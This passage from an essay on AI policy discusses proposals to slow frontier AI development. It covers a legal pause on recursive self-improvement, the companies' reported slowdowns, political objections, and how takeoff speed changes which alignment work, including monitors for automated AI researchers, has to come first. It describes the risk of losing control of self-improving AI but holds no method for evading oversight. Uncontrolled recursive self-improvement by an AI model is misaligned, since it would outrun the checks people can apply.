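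In a sequel published at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He asks instead for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from letting an advanced model improve AI capabilities on its own, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

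A fixed wait has more effect the faster AI develops. Suppose a model takes 120 days to help build its successor. A 90-day wait makes each generation take 210 days, which is 75% longer. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make each generation take 120 days, four times as long. However fast building became, generations would still be at least 90 days apart. Developers could weaken the effect by continuing to build with the previous model during the wait.

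Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model's results to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Since mid-October, it has given six METR researchers access similar to employees' access. Digi24 reports that Anthropic has moved staff into safety and security work and plans to move another 100.

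OpenAI has also slowed some of its development. But both companies kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and Anthropic released two in November. They say they intend to slow this work, not stop it.

### Objections to slowing down

Six weeks is about 3% of the four years of sequential research in the example above. The pause may gain less than that, because rivals can keep working. If the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for a year, a rival builds the first dangerous system only about three months later than the leader would have. Unless the followers slow down too, a pause delays the first dangerous system by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

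Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, quotes figures from Amodei's second essay showing that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if every American company slowed down, this would therefore gain a year at most. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would require China to slow down as well, or the American lead to grow. He supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which might increase the lead but could also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

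Neither the American nor the Chinese government has been keen on a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some critics suspected it was a marketing exercise before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

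Others object to who would be in charge. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, as saying that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the established companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. These objections are reasons to design the law carefully, but they don't show that extra time would be useless.

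Critics on the safety side think the plan does too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encourages others to race too. He doesn't think spreading Anthropic's safety standards through the industry makes up for this, because he considers those standards woefully inadequate.

The political prospects have changed a little since October. American legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto one.

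### Which work comes first

The ten-year example gives a rough schedule. Suppose that once the first useful AI scientist appears, AI makes the six years of shared work 20 times as fast but doesn't speed up the four years of sequential work. The whole project would then take 4.3 years. If takeoff lasts T years, researchers must finish 4.3 − T years of sequential work before it begins. Each year added by slowing takeoff reduces that amount by a year.

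The table applies this to three lengths of takeoff. Nobody knows which to expect, which is a good reason to start the long theoretical projects now. Nearsightedness is still a reason not to bet everything on one theory, and work on current systems may show which theories are worth pursuing.

| Length of takeoff | Sequential work to finish beforehand | What comes first | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
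| Fast (six months) | 3.8 of the 4 years | Basic theory, and agreements on slowing down, which nobody could negotiate in time later | Fixes for failures that people can already measure |
| Medium (two years) | 2.3 of the 4 years | The longest theoretical projects, and reliable tests and monitors for automated researchers | Most of the work that AI can share out |
| Slow (five years) | None | Studying failures in current systems and training more researchers | Methods for much more capable systems, until researchers can study something closer to them |
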